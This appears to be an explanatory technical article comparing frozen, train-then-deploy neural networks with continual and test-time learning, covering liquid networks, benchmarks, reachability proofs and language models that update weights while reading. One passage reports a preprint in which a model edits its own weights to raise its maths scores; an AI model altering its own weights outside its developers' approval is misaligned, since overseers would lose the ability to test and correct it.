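# Neural Networks That Compute and Learn Continuously, Compared with Separate Training and Deployment

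## What it means to separate training from use, and to stop separating them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sensor reading, into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights usually start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the network on an input, and deployment is the point at which people or machines begin to rely on the outputs.

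For most systems, developers train a network, test it, and then deploy it with weights that no longer change. This practice is called train-then-deploy, and the deployed network is called a frozen model. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that this is easy to forget with chatbots. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. When Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a user, the software is fetching notes from a separate database.

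A frozen model still has a state, its current internal activity, which changes as input arrives. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural network families, follows dynamical systems theory in defining the state as a set of variables that, together with the present input, is enough to determine what happens next without the full history. A language model's activity at the tenth message of a conversation depends on the previous nine, and its replies change accordingly, while its weights stay the same.

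People use "continuous" for two different departures from the usual pattern, one in how a network computes and the other in how it learns, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a continuous-time network, a differential equation defines the state at every moment, not only at numbered steps, but the weights may never change after training. Online learning updates the weights from each example, or small group of examples, as it arrives. Continual learning has the more ambitious goal of learning from a changing stream of examples for a long time while keeping earlier abilities.

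### Why freezing became the normal practice

The plainest reason to separate training from use is that it simplifies testing. Google's engineering course *Production ML systems* says that under "static" training, its name for train-then-deploy, a team needs to develop and test the model only once. Under "dynamic" training, a team retrains the model continuously, or at least often, and has to keep building, testing and releasing new versions. A test result describes one particular set of weights, so it still applies to the model in use if those weights don't change. Developers can also save the weights at one moment as a checkpoint and restore them if a later version goes wrong.

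The economic reason for separating training from use is that training a large model costs a great deal, while copying its weights costs almost nothing. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), when critics complain that models need vastly more examples than people do, defenders of the current approach reply that training is a one-time cost, spread over billions of user sessions. If every copy learned from its own user, the developer would soon have as many models as users, and could learn rather little about one by testing another.

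Identical copies also behave reproducibly. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard picture of a frontier model, in which the parameters are fixed and no information carries over from one interaction to another. A given input therefore always produces the same probability distribution of outputs, whoever asks and whenever. The outputs themselves can vary, because language models choose their words partly at random. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, puts the point in commercial terms in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Security is another reason to keep the weights fixed. Transformer argues that if user feedback changed a chatbot's weights, bad actors could easily push it into racism, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably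 wear away its original training.

A model frozen after training can't adapt when the world changes. Distribution shift is a change in the data a system receives, relative to the data its developers trained it on. Google gives the example of a model that predicts whether users will buy flowers, whose developers trained it once, on purchases from July and August. It works for several months, then fails badly around Valentine's Day because the relation it learned between its inputs and people's purchases no longer holds.

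Resuming training has its own drawback. A network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights serve many abilities, and an update that reduces the error on new examples does nothing to preserve performance on old ones unless somebody includes them again. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is no less inevitable in large language models. Mixing old data with new or limiting changes to the most important weights is a partial remedy. A blunter one is to retrain on everything the model already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive.

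### Two equations for two kinds of change

A pair of coupled equations keeps the two kinds of change apart:

τ_x · dx/dt = f(x, u; w)

τ_w · dw/dt = g(x, u, r; w)

Here x is the state, w the weights, u the input, and r feedback, such as a correct answer, a reward, a user's correction, or an error signal that the network computes itself. dx/dt and dw/dt are the rates at which the state and the weights change. The function f determines how the state changes, and g is the learning rule. The constants τ_x and τ_w set how fast x and w change. A larger constant means slower change, and τ_w is much larger than τ_x in most designs.

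Suppose a unit has one weight, w, and f = −x + wu. With w = 0.5 and a steady input u = 1, the activity x rises towards 0.5, covering about 63% of the distance in a time τ_x. When the input stops, x decays to zero and the unit keeps no trace of the input. Now suppose the unit also has a learning rule, g = (r − x)u, with feedback r = 0.6. While the input is on, x is below 0.6, so g is positive and w slowly rises until wu reaches 0.6. When the input stops, x again decays to zero, but w stays at 0.6, so the unit will respond differently to the next input.

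Train-then-deploy runs both equations during training, then sets dw/dt = 0 in use while the first equation keeps running. Frequent retraining of the kind that Google calls dynamic can fall in between, because the weights stay fixed between releases and jump at each one.

The learning rule g need not be an ordinary training algorithm. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a pool of practice maths problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. The researchers call the separation between training and inference "a limit of our tools". Their evidence is thin so far. They tested one model family on maths tasks only,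 the work has not been peer reviewed, and smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. Each session also began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve every self-made model before release, which would partly restore the separation between training and use.

In the two equations, the choice about x is independent of the choice about w. The state can move in numbered steps or in continuous time, the weights can stop changing at deployment or continue to change, and all four combinations exist.

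| | Weights fixed in use | Weights change in use |
|---|---|---|
| **State moves in numbered steps** | A deployed large language model | Titans, a Google design in which a small memory module updates its weights as text comes in |
| **State moves in continuous time** | A liquid neural network | A predictive coding network whose connections keep adjusting as it perceives |

Titans is a mixed case because the larger core model beside the memory module stays frozen. The networks in the bottom row count as continuous-time because a differential equation defines them, even though ordinary computers simulate that equation in small steps.

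Al Mubasher and Awad also support the separation, classifying networks by the form of their state dynamics on one axis and by how they learn on another. They observe that two networks with identical dynamics can land in completely different places in this classification depending only on how people train them. They also warn that they use "static" for a network with no persistent state, while other writers use it for parameters that stay fixed during inference, so the word can cause the same confusion between state and learning. The two axes are not fully independent, however, because in their account the choice of dynamics determines which gradients and other learning signals are available, making some combinations harder to train than others.

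### Where a change is kept

The equations fit a bare network. A chatbot or a software agent wraps the network in other machinery, and that machinery can store things too. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort such systems by the object that carries the adaptation. They distinguish a frozen baseline and three levels of continual learning:

- **Frozen.** The system treats every query independently, and nothing in its behaviour adapts from one turn or session to another.
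- **In-context (CL1).** Information builds up over the turns of one session, inside the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. It disappears when the session ends.
- **Storage-based (CL2).** The system writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory feature or an agent's files, and reads it back in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
- **Parameter-based (CL3).** Experience after deployment changes the system's parameters, usually the network's weights, and the change persists across sessions.

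One system can combine several of these. They use "frozen" more strictly than is common, since the word usually means only that a model's weights are fixed. An ordinary chatbot in mid-conversation has fixed weights but is still at CL1. Their main focus excludes fine-tuning that a user starts deliberately and new versions from the developer, because neither happens automatically in response to experience.

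Their formal description covers all the levels at once. After turn t of session s, the system has an internal state z, which may include past inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights themselves. The input, the output and feedback from the environment update z, and the answer to a query x comes from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value. So z combines the activity and the weights from the two equations with the notes. This suits their argument that evaluators should follow how behaviour changes over time, but a change in z doesn't necessarily mean that any weight changed.

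*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, suggests locating an improvement by clearing the context, removing the stored records or restoring the weights. Suppose an assistant has stopped making a mistake. If the mistake returns in a fresh session with its stored notes intact, the correction was in the context. If it returns only after someone deletes the notes, the correction was in storage. An improvement that survives both changes is probably in the weights, and restoring the old checkpoint should remove it.

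The check is worth making because the term "continual learning" now covers more than it once did. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, gives two definitions. In the classical setting, continual learning adapts a network's parameters to a sequence of tasks or to changing data. For agents, it updates stored state, parameters, or both. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes each method by when the new capability develops, where it accumulates and what drives the update, and treats the classical setting as one combination among many. A product said to "learn continually" may therefore only be saving notes to a text file.

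Whether that matters to the user is still debated. Patel sets out the case that weight updates may be unnecessary, because if people need six months on the job to become productive, a long enough context window might hold those six months of experience. Transformer compares a chatbot with memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and can only check his notes. Notes have a clear advantage for anyone who has to verify the system, because a person can read and delete a note but cannot do the same with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

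### A network with no separate phases

Kataoka and Doya (2026), in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, describe a network that matches the pair of equations almost symbol for symbol. Predictive coding is a hypothesis about the brain's cortex. Some neurons hold the current guess about the world and send predictions to the layer below, while others compare each prediction with what actually arrives and send the error back up. In one version of the model, the internal state η of a layer follows

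τ_inference · dη/dt = −η + η_prior + Wᵀε

where η_prior is what the surrounding neurons lead the layer to expect, ε is the prediction error from below and W holds the connections that carry predictions. The connections within a layer, W_rec, obey

τ_plasticity · dW_rec/dt = (μ − μ_prior)μᵀ

with μ for the firing rates and μ_prior for the rates that expectation alone would produce. A connection strengthens when the neuron at its far end fires more than expected while the neuron feeding it is active. No outside teacher supplies the feedback r. Both rules descend, approximately in the case of the state, on a single quantity called variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising the input is.

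Kataoka and Doya's simulated network has two layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, and receives sequences of handwritten digits in which the image changes every 20 time steps. Each step changes the state by 0.1 times the right-hand side of its equation and the weights by 0.002 times the right-hand side of theirs, so the time constants are 10 and 500 steps. If its target were fixed, the state would close about 88% of the gap while one digit is shown. The weights change over about 25 digits, or about two full sequences of 240 steps. Kataoka and Doya expect the fast dynamics to handle the digits being shown and the slow dynamics to handle the dataset as a whole.

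They write that the model "does not have separate training and inference phases", but they separate the two in their experiment. After 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, they freeze the connections and record the activity on sequences from a different subset of images. The free energy of the first layer tends to rise when the digit changes and to fall rapidly over the next several steps. Because the connections are frozen, the fall must come from changes in the network's state. With learning on, the curve would have mixed the effects of inference and learning. The frozen test doesn't show how a network that keeps learning would behave, for instance whether a long run of nines would spoil its response to zeros.

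### Whether an ordinary network can answer while it learns

*Learning-Inference Concurrency in DynamicGate-MLP* (Choi, 2026), a preprint, claims that dense networks, the ordinary kind in which every weight takes part in every computation, cannot learn and run inference at the same time. Choi argues that if the weights change during inference, a repeated input may get a new answer, so inference no longer computes a well-defined function. The proposed alternative, DynamicGate-MLP, adds gates that switch parts of the network on or off for each input, and it updates the gates, or a selected portion of the weights, while it runs.

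The claim fails under the preprint's own definition. Choi calls inference at time t well defined if the output is exactly what the network computes from the input with some set of parameters. A dense network can compute its output with weights W_t and then update them to W_{t+1}. The output is then exactly what the network computes with W_t, so it meets the definition. Choi's proof for the gated network also relies on computing the output before the update, and no step of it needs a gate. The preprint's review of earlier work even includes dynamic evaluation, a method that keeps updating a language model's parameters as it predicts.

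If one process rewrites the weights while another is halfway through a computation, the output can come from a mix of old and new weights that matches no single version of the network. Choi describes the standard solution, which is to serve users from one copy of the weights, train another, and synchronise them from time to time. This also works for dense networks.

Gating may still have a narrower advantage. If an update changes only weights that a given input does not use, and the gates stay the same, the network's output for that input does not change. Dense networks offer no such guarantee. Other inputs do use those weights, however, so their outputs can change. Choi trained several networks on clean data and then let them adapt to a shifted stream. With updates confined to weights of low current contribution, three gated versions recovered much of their accuracy on the shifted data but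 lost between 5 and 16 percentage points on the clean data. The experiments did not include a fair comparison with the dense network, which would have required updating its ordinary weights on the same stream. One experiment skipped the dense network in every mode, and the other adapted only gate parameters, which the dense network lacks, so its accuracy barely changed (28.48% to 28.56%).

The only part of Choi's argument that holds is that a learning network, with or without gates, may answer the same question differently tomorrow. This makes the network harder to test, but it does not make inference undefined.

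### When it pays to keep learning

A toy problem with a single weight shows the benefits and drawbacks of continued learning. At each step, a target moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The learner receives only a noisy observation of the target, with independent noise of variance s. It then moves its estimate a fraction h of the way towards the observed value. In the notation of the two equations, the estimate is w, the observation is r, the learning rule is g = r − w, and h corresponds to 1/τ_w.

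Call the error variance P. One update shrinks the old error by a factor 1 − h, lets in a fraction h of the observation noise, and then the target moves again, so once things have settled

P = (1 − h)²P + h²s + q, which gives P = (h²s + q) / (h(2 − h)).

This holds for h between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the estimate diverges. The comparison is with a frozen model, generously assumed to be perfect on the day of release. Its expected squared error after t steps is qt.

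Let s = 1 and q = 0.0001, so that the target moves very little compared with the noise. With h = 0.01, the learner's error settles at about 0.010, and the frozen model's error exceeds that after about 100 steps. With h = 0.5, the learner's error settles at about 0.33, and the frozen model's error takes more than 3,300 steps to exceed that. The larger step size does worse because it copies more observation noise into the weight, and this noise accounts for nearly all of the error. A step size that is too small also does badly. With h = 0.0001, the error settles at about 0.50, almost all of it because the weight lags behind the target. The best step size for these values is very close to 0.01, roughly the square root of q/s.

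If the target does not move, q is zero and the frozen model stays perfect, while the learner keeps an error of hs/(2 − h), about 0.005 at h = 0.01. The frozen model therefore has the lower error at any fixed step size. Real frozen models start with some error, so the crossover would come earlier.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. Valentine's Day changes the data suddenly, and after a sudden change the learner with h = 0.01 needs 69 steps to halve its error, while the learner with h = 0.5 needs one. A step size that suits slow drift will therefore adapt too slowly to a holiday. The designer has to choose h, or decide to freeze the model, before knowing how the data will change, so Google tells engineers to monitor the incoming data even when the model is static. The toy model also leaves out forgetting, because its single weight stores only one thing. In a full network, a correction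 for one input changes weights that other inputs depend on.

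## Liquid neural networks: continuous time with fixed weights

One way to help a network cope with changing input is to keep its weights fixed and make its state more flexible, which avoids weight updates that interfere with one another. Liquid neural networks are the best-known attempt at this. A differential equation describes how their state changes over time, and each neuron's speed of response depends on its current input. Their weights stay fixed after training, although press coverage and some research papers suggest otherwise.

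### From circuits to differential equations

In the 1980s the physicist John Hopfield described a continuous-time network as a circuit of amplifiers, resistors and capacitors. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) recounts how the circuit settles into a low point of an "energy landscape". An engineer could therefore encode an optimisation problem in the wiring and read off a solution once the circuit came to rest, but the circuit could do nothing except settle.

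Continuous-time recurrent networks are more general. In these, the state x of a neuron follows

dx/dt = −x/τ + f

where τ is a fixed time constant and f is a trained function of the input u and the states of the other neurons. The first term is a leak that pulls x back towards zero. Funahashi and Nakamura proved in 1993 that a large enough network of this kind can follow any smooth dynamical system for a finite time, as closely as desired. Ordinary recurrent networks are close relatives. With τ = 1 and a step of one time unit, the new state is x + (−x + f) = f, which is the update rule of a standard recurrent network. According to Razzaq and colleagues, hardly anyone noticed this for decades.

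Neural ordinary differential equations, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, drop the leak and use a neural network to define the whole rate of change. Al Mubasher and Awad describe them as the limit of a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Each correction amounts to one step of a numerical solver, which approximates an equation's solution in many small steps. As the corrections become smaller and more numerous, the sequence of layer outputs approaches a smooth curve. "Time" in a neural differential equation can therefore mean depth in the network rather than physical time.

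This freedom can require a lot of computation, because training can produce a stiff equation, in which some quantities change far faster than others. The solver then needs hundreds or thousands of tiny steps.

### How a liquid neuron works

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, restored the leak and changed how the input enters:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x)

They borrowed this form from models of nerve cells in small animals, in which a leak drains the cell's voltage while incoming signals pull it towards a set level. (These cells pass on graded values, unlike the pulses in the spiking networks that run on neuromorphic chips.) A is the level, which training sets, and f is the strength of the pull. Collecting the terms in x gives

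dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

The bracketed term determines how fast x moves, so the neuron's effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf). Setting dx/dt to zero gives the resting value, τfA/(1 + τf).

With τ = 1 and A = 1, a weak input with f = 0.1 gives a time constant of 0.91 and a resting value of 0.09. A strong input with f = 9 gives a time constant of 0.1 and a resting value of 0.9. When the strong input arrives, the neuron covers 63% of the distance from 0.09 to 0.9 in 0.1 time units. When the weak input returns, it takes 0.91 units to cover the same share of the way back. The neuron therefore responds quickly to a strong signal and decays slowly afterward, with no change to any weight. An ordinary continuous-time neuron with τ = 1 would have a time constant of 1 in both cases, and would rest at 0.1 for the weak input and 9 for the strong one.

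However, f determines both a neuron's speed and its resting value. A single neuron can't respond quickly and also rest near zero unless A is near zero, so a network needs several neurons with different constants to get both.

### Replacing the solver with a formula

The variable speed makes the equation awkward to simulate. Take the neuron above with f = 9, starting from zero, and advance it in steps of 0.5. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the step length. It gives 4.5, then −13.5, and the numbers keep growing. Hasani and colleagues designed a "fused" solver that uses the new state wherever x appears linearly in the equation:

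x_new = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

The same steps now give 0.75, 0.875 and 0.896, approaching the correct 0.9. The network repeats this update several times for each input, which increases the computation. When Hasani and colleagues ran untrained networks with a standard variable-step solver and one choice of activation function, the liquid network averaged 81 steps per input, compared with about 4 for a continuous-time recurrent network.

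Hasani and a larger group published a way round the solver in 2022, the closed-form continuous-time network. If f stays constant between two inputs, the liquid equation is linear and has an exact solution. The state approaches its resting value x* exponentially:

x(t + Δ) = x* + (x(t) − x*)·e^(−Δ/τ_sys)

where τ_sys is the effective time constant. For the example neuron, starting at 0.09 when the strong input arrives, a single evaluation gives 0.60 after 0.1 time units. The solver is unnecessary because the formula jumps straight to the end of the interval.

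In a real network f depends on the states of the neurons, which move during the interval, so the exact solution no longer applies. The closed-form network uses an approximation with three trained functions, f, g and h:

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + (1 − σ(−f·t))·h

Here t is the elapsed time and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. As t grows, the state shifts from g towards h (for positive f), at a rate that depends on the input. *MTLiquid* (2026), which applies the method to health monitoring, points out that irregular gaps between measurements need no special treatment, because t is another input to the gate. The formula can also give the state at any moment without computing the moments before it. *Liquid Fourier Latent Dynamics Networks for fast GPU-based numerical simulations* (2024) uses this property to simulate the heart.

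The approximation is looser than a reader might expect from the name. When no time has passed, t = 0 and σ(0) = 0.5, so the formula returns the average of g and h, whereas the true solution would return the neuron's existing state. The closed-form network is better understood as a new design that developers train in its own right than as a fast solver for an existing liquid network.

*MTLiquid* puts the speed-up over solver-based liquid networks at roughly tenfold, and Al Mubasher and Awad report at least that much on control benchmarks. Razzaq and colleagues, however, found their closed-form network slower. On a sequence of 1,024 inputs, it took 15.4 seconds and their liquid network with the fused solver took 12.7, even though the closed-form network needed fewer than half as many arithmetic operations. Software overhead probably explains the difference, since they re-implemented models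 that lacked a reference version for their framework. Removing the solver eliminates only the inner loop, so the network must still process its inputs in order. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can process a whole sequence in parallel and took 0.012 seconds in the same test.

### The car and the drone

A lane-keeping test made liquid networks famous. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used recordings of human drivers to train a network to turn camera images into steering commands. Convolutional layers, a standard design for images, reduced each image to 32 features. A liquid network of 19 neurons then computed the steering command. Its wiring is loosely based on the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* and has 253 connections, compared with 969 if fully wired (19 × 32 from the features and 19 × 19 among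 the neurons).

Lechner and colleagues compared the small network with baselines that included a conventional convolutional network and two other recurrent designs. They reported that it generalised better and withstood camera noise better than much larger networks. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that the network focuses on the kerb and the horizon, and that the researchers could identify every cell's role in a driving decision, which he calls impossible for larger models.

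That claim covers only the 19 neurons, not the convolutional layers, which hold most of the weights and determine what the 32 features represent. The comparison also introduced liquid neurons and sparse wiring together, so some of the robustness may come from the wiring, or from having few trainable parameters in the part of the network that steers.

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) focused on distribution shift in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained networks on a human pilot's flights towards a target in a forest, then let the networks fly a drone in other seasons and in urban surroundings, with no further training. They also tested them with noisy images and with the target rotated or partly hidden. Liquid networks reached the target more reliably than the other recurrent and convolutional networks they tried. Because the weights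 stayed fixed, the drone relied on features of the task picked out in training that still applied in the new surroundings, rather than on learning during flight. This is arguably more useful than learning during flight to someone who has to certify the drone.

The group that invented the networks ran both experiments, using tasks on which a small controller can do well. Razzaq and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, accept that the worm-like wiring makes the networks robust to distribution shift, but find that it does not improve accuracy on large benchmarks with plentiful data.

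### How liquid networks compare on benchmarks

In initial tests, Hasani and colleagues' network beat four others on four of seven prediction tasks. Its clearest win was on road traffic, where its squared error was 0.099, against 0.169 for an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network from the 1990s. On room occupancy it led by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It lost to the LSTM on handwritten digits, and Hasani and colleagues advise against using it to learn long-term dependencies.

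Razzaq and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They gave every model one layer, a width of 64 and the same training settings, and tested them on four data sets: digits converted into irregular events, hospital records (PhysioNet), measurements from an electricity transformer (ETTm1) and weather records from Jena, Germany. The PhysioNet score is an AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The ETTm1 and Jena scores measure error, so lower is better. The GRU in the table is a simplified relative of the LSTM, and the CT-GRU is its continuous-time version.

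| Model | Digits (accuracy) | PhysioNet (AUC) | ETTm1 (error) | Jena (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 0.52 | 1.25 | 2.36 |
| GRU | 91.6% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| Continuous-time recurrent network | 97.5% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| CT-GRU | 98.6% | 0.84 | 0.13 | 1.45 |
| Liquid time-constant network | 93.0% | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| Closed-form network | 96.1% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 2.54 |

Neither liquid model had the best result on any task, and a plain GRU beat both on the hospital records, where irregular timing was expected to favour them. The continuous-time recurrent network is the most informative comparison because its time constant is fixed, while the liquid network's varies. It did better than the liquid network on the digits, the hospital records and the weather, and about equally well on the transformer data. In the 2020 experiments, the liquid network had beaten it on six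 of seven tasks.

These results do not show that the variable time constant is useless. Razzaq and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, included their own designs in the comparison, and call their results illustrative. The LSTM scored close to chance on the hospital records and had over nine times the GRU's error on the transformer data, which is unlikely for a well-tuned LSTM. The lack of tuning may have hurt the liquid network too. Still, if liquid neurons had a large general advantage, some of it should have appeared even with one set of ordinary settings.

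### Whether liquid networks "learn on the job"

In January 2021, MIT's news office introduced liquid networks to the public as a kind of network that "learns on the job". Technical papers sometimes use similar language. *Towards Green AI-Native Networks*, a 2025 paper on the energy use of mobile phone base stations, describes liquid networks as letting "the parameters of the equations" change over time.

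In the algorithms that Hasani and colleagues published, the trained parameters include the connection weights, the base time constants τ and the levels A. The procedure that runs the network reads these parameters and returns a new state. Only the training procedure changes them, and it needs the correct answers to compute an error. The coefficient 1/τ + f varies in use because f depends on the input and the state. Engineers can sometimes reasonably call this coefficient a parameter, but learning should leave a lasting change, and the coefficient returns to its old value when the input and the state do.

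In the worked example, the neuron's state rises to 0.9 under the strong input, then falls back toward 0.09. About 4.2 time units after the input ends, 99% of the difference between those values has gone. Another strong input would then produce nearly the same response as the first, however many had come before. Resetting the state removes the remaining difference.

An LSTM behaves in much the same way. Its forget gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from each input, that sets how much of the old state to keep. Razzaq and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an effective time constant of 1/(1 − gate) steps, so a gate of 0.5 gives a memory of about two steps and a gate of 0.9 gives about ten. Standard LSTMs were therefore adjusting their speed to the input long before liquid networks appeared, and people don't describe an LSTM with frozen weights as learning during deployment. *Accuracy,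 Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, uses a better term, "memory span", for what liquid neurons adjust.

Engineers who use liquid networks train them first and then deploy them. *Blockage Prediction in Directional mmWave Links Using Liquid Time Constant Network* (2023) describes one that predicts when an obstacle will interrupt a high-frequency radio link. After training offline on signals recorded before earlier blockages, the network makes a prediction at every time slot. If the operator moved the antenna and the signals that precede a blockage changed, someone would have to retrain the network.

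### Liquid Foundation Models and the Continuous Thought Machine

Several of the inventors founded Liquid AI, whose Liquid Foundation Models are language models. Razzaq and colleagues call the LFM2 family "liquid-inspired" and give its size as 350 million to 8.3 billion weights. In the version with 1.2 billion weights, ten of the sixteen blocks are short convolutions, each of which mixes a token (a word or part of a word) with the two tokens before it. The other six use attention, the standard mechanism of transformers. Each convolution block multiplies its signals by numbers that it computes from the input, once before the mixing and once after. LFM2 keeps only this input-dependent gating from the liquid neuron. It is not a continuous-time network, because it has no differential equation, solver or time constant and its state advances one token at a time. Like other deployed language models,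 it keeps its weights fixed in use.

The Continuous Thought Machine, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in 2025, is also less continuous than its name suggests, because it computes in discrete internal steps called ticks. It runs a series of ticks for each input, even a single still image, and can use more of them for a harder input. Every neuron has its own small set of weights for processing the recent history of its incoming signals, and the network bases its output on how the activity of different neurons synchronises over the ticks. Only training sets the weights, so "thought" here means extra computation on a changing state.

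### What fixed weights make it possible to check

A liquid neuron's state stays bounded, however extreme the input. Suppose A is positive and f is never negative. At x = 0 the equation gives dx/dt = fA, which is zero or positive, so x can't fall below zero. At x = A it gives dx/dt = −A/τ, which is negative, so x can't rise above A. A state that starts between 0 and A therefore stays in that range. Hasani and colleagues prove the general version for a neuron with many connections, and also show that its time constant stays between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is a bound that depends on the connection weights.

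Their proofs assume that f is a sigmoid, which is never negative. The same paper also offers tanh as a possible f, which can be negative. With τ = 2 and f held at −0.9, the coefficient of x becomes +0.4 and the state grows exponentially. An engineer who relies on the guarantee therefore has to check which function the software uses.

A bounded state is a weak guarantee, since a steering network's state can stay within its bounds while the car drives off the road. Reachability analysis can give a stronger guarantee. It starts from a set of possible states and inputs and computes a region that contains every state the system could enter by a given time. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe under those assumptions. Suppose that f can take any value between 0.1 and 9 in the example neuron, and that x starts at 0.09. x rises fastest if f stays at 9, so after 0.1 time units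 x must lie between 0.09 and 0.60. That rules out a jump to 0.8, which the general bound of 0 to 1 would allow.

With many neurons, each f depends on the other states, and the true region takes on a complicated shape. Analysts enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box. Each enclosure includes some states that the network could never reach, the next step carries these forward, and eventually the region may be too large to prove anything. Cutting it into smaller boxes helps, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten slices for each of 19 neurons make 10^19 boxes. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this computation by sampling trajectories, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability instead of with certainty.

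A faster algorithm would not be enough to prove that a car steering by camera stays in its lane. The proof also requires a description of every image the road might produce and a model of how each steering command changes the next image, and nobody has an exact version of either. The 19 neurons are few enough to analyse on their own, but their inputs come from a larger network that processes an open-ended range of camera images.

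All of these calculations treat the weights as constants. One update can change W, A and f, and therefore every bound and reachable region calculated from them. A proof for a network that keeps learning also has to cover the learning rule, as engineers attempt to do in adaptive flight control.

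## Language models that update weights while they read

A liquid network loses an input once its state has decayed. Transformers avoid this loss because their attention layers save two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token they read. The layers then compare every new token with all the saved keys. This gives nearly perfect recall of whatever is in the context window, but the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text.

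In test-time training, a model keeps training while it is in use, with the text it is reading as the training data, so its weights store information from that text. Most versions discard these weight changes when the text ends. In those versions the weights act as a state, which makes these models the hardest to classify by the distinction between state and weights.

### Learning from the prompt

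During ordinary training, a stored document supplies the correct next token at every position. A prompt supplies correct answers in the same way, because the token after each position is already there. Test-time training uses them in a loop:

1. The model reads a token and predicts the next one.
2. The software compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and computes the error.
3. It adjusts a chosen subset of the weights to reduce the error, as in ordinary training.
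4. The model carries on reading with the altered weights.

Suppose a novel introduces a character called Ilse Brandt. At the first mention, the model gives "Brandt" a low probability after "Ilse", so the error is large and the weight update raises that probability. Two hundred pages later, the model may complete the name correctly even if its attention no longer reaches the first mention.

### How one association damages another

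The simplest memory of this kind is a matrix W that returns a value v when given a key k. Its learning rule is

W ← W + h(v − Wk)kᵀ

The memory currently returns Wk for the key k, so the error is v − Wk. Multiplying the error by kᵀ applies the correction to the weights that this key uses. If the key has length one, a single update removes a fraction h of the error.

If h = 0.5 and W starts at (0, 0), the memory returns 0 for the key k = (1, 0). Storing v = 2 under that key gives an error of 2, and W becomes (1, 0). Storing the same pair again gives an error of 1, and W becomes (1.5, 0), so the memory now returns 1.5 for this key. For a second key, (0.6, 0.8), the memory returns 0.9. Storing v = 0 under it gives an error of −0.9, and W becomes (1.23, −0.36). The first key now returns 1.23 instead of 1.5, although the value paired with it is still 2.

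The damage, a small example of catastrophic forgetting, comes from the overlap between the keys. If the second key had been (0, 1), the memory would already have returned 0 for it and no weight would have moved. The memory has enough capacity for both pairs, because W = (2, −1.5) returns exactly 2 for the first key and 0 for the second. Alternating between the two pairs many times would bring W close to that solution, but a model that reads a text only once can't do this.

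### Preparing the starting weights

A language model that has had only ordinary training is bad at learning by updating its weights as it reads, because that training reduced the error of its current weights without accounting for how much an update would improve them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) prepares the starting weights, W₀, with two nested loops. The inner loop reads a training document and updates the weights as it would in use. The outer loop adds up the prediction errors made during that reading and changes W₀ so that the same process would have produced less error. This requires computing how the total error depends on W₀ through all the updates, which means taking gradients of gradients.

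An example with a single weight, w, shows why the best starting point for a model that updates differs from the best frozen model. Suppose half of all documents have the loss ½w² and the other half (w − 1)². The best frozen model has w = 2/3, a compromise between the two. Suppose instead that the model makes one gradient update with step size 0.5 before the loss is measured. On the second kind of document, the update moves any starting weight to 1 and removes the error, but on the first kind it only halves w. The best starting weight is therefore 0, because it already minimizes the loss on the first kind and the update removes the error on the second.

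Tandon and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer with its attention layers removed, so that it could use only the current token. Updating an ordinarily trained version during use barely helped. With prepared starting weights and the same kind of update, the network performed almost as well as one with full attention over 128 tokens.

Updating the weights after every token is slow on long texts, because each update has to wait for the one before, and a single odd token can badly distort the weights. The full method therefore averages the gradient over 1,000 tokens before each update. The weights contain no information about the current batch until that update, so the model relies on an attention window over the latest 8,000 tokens for that information.

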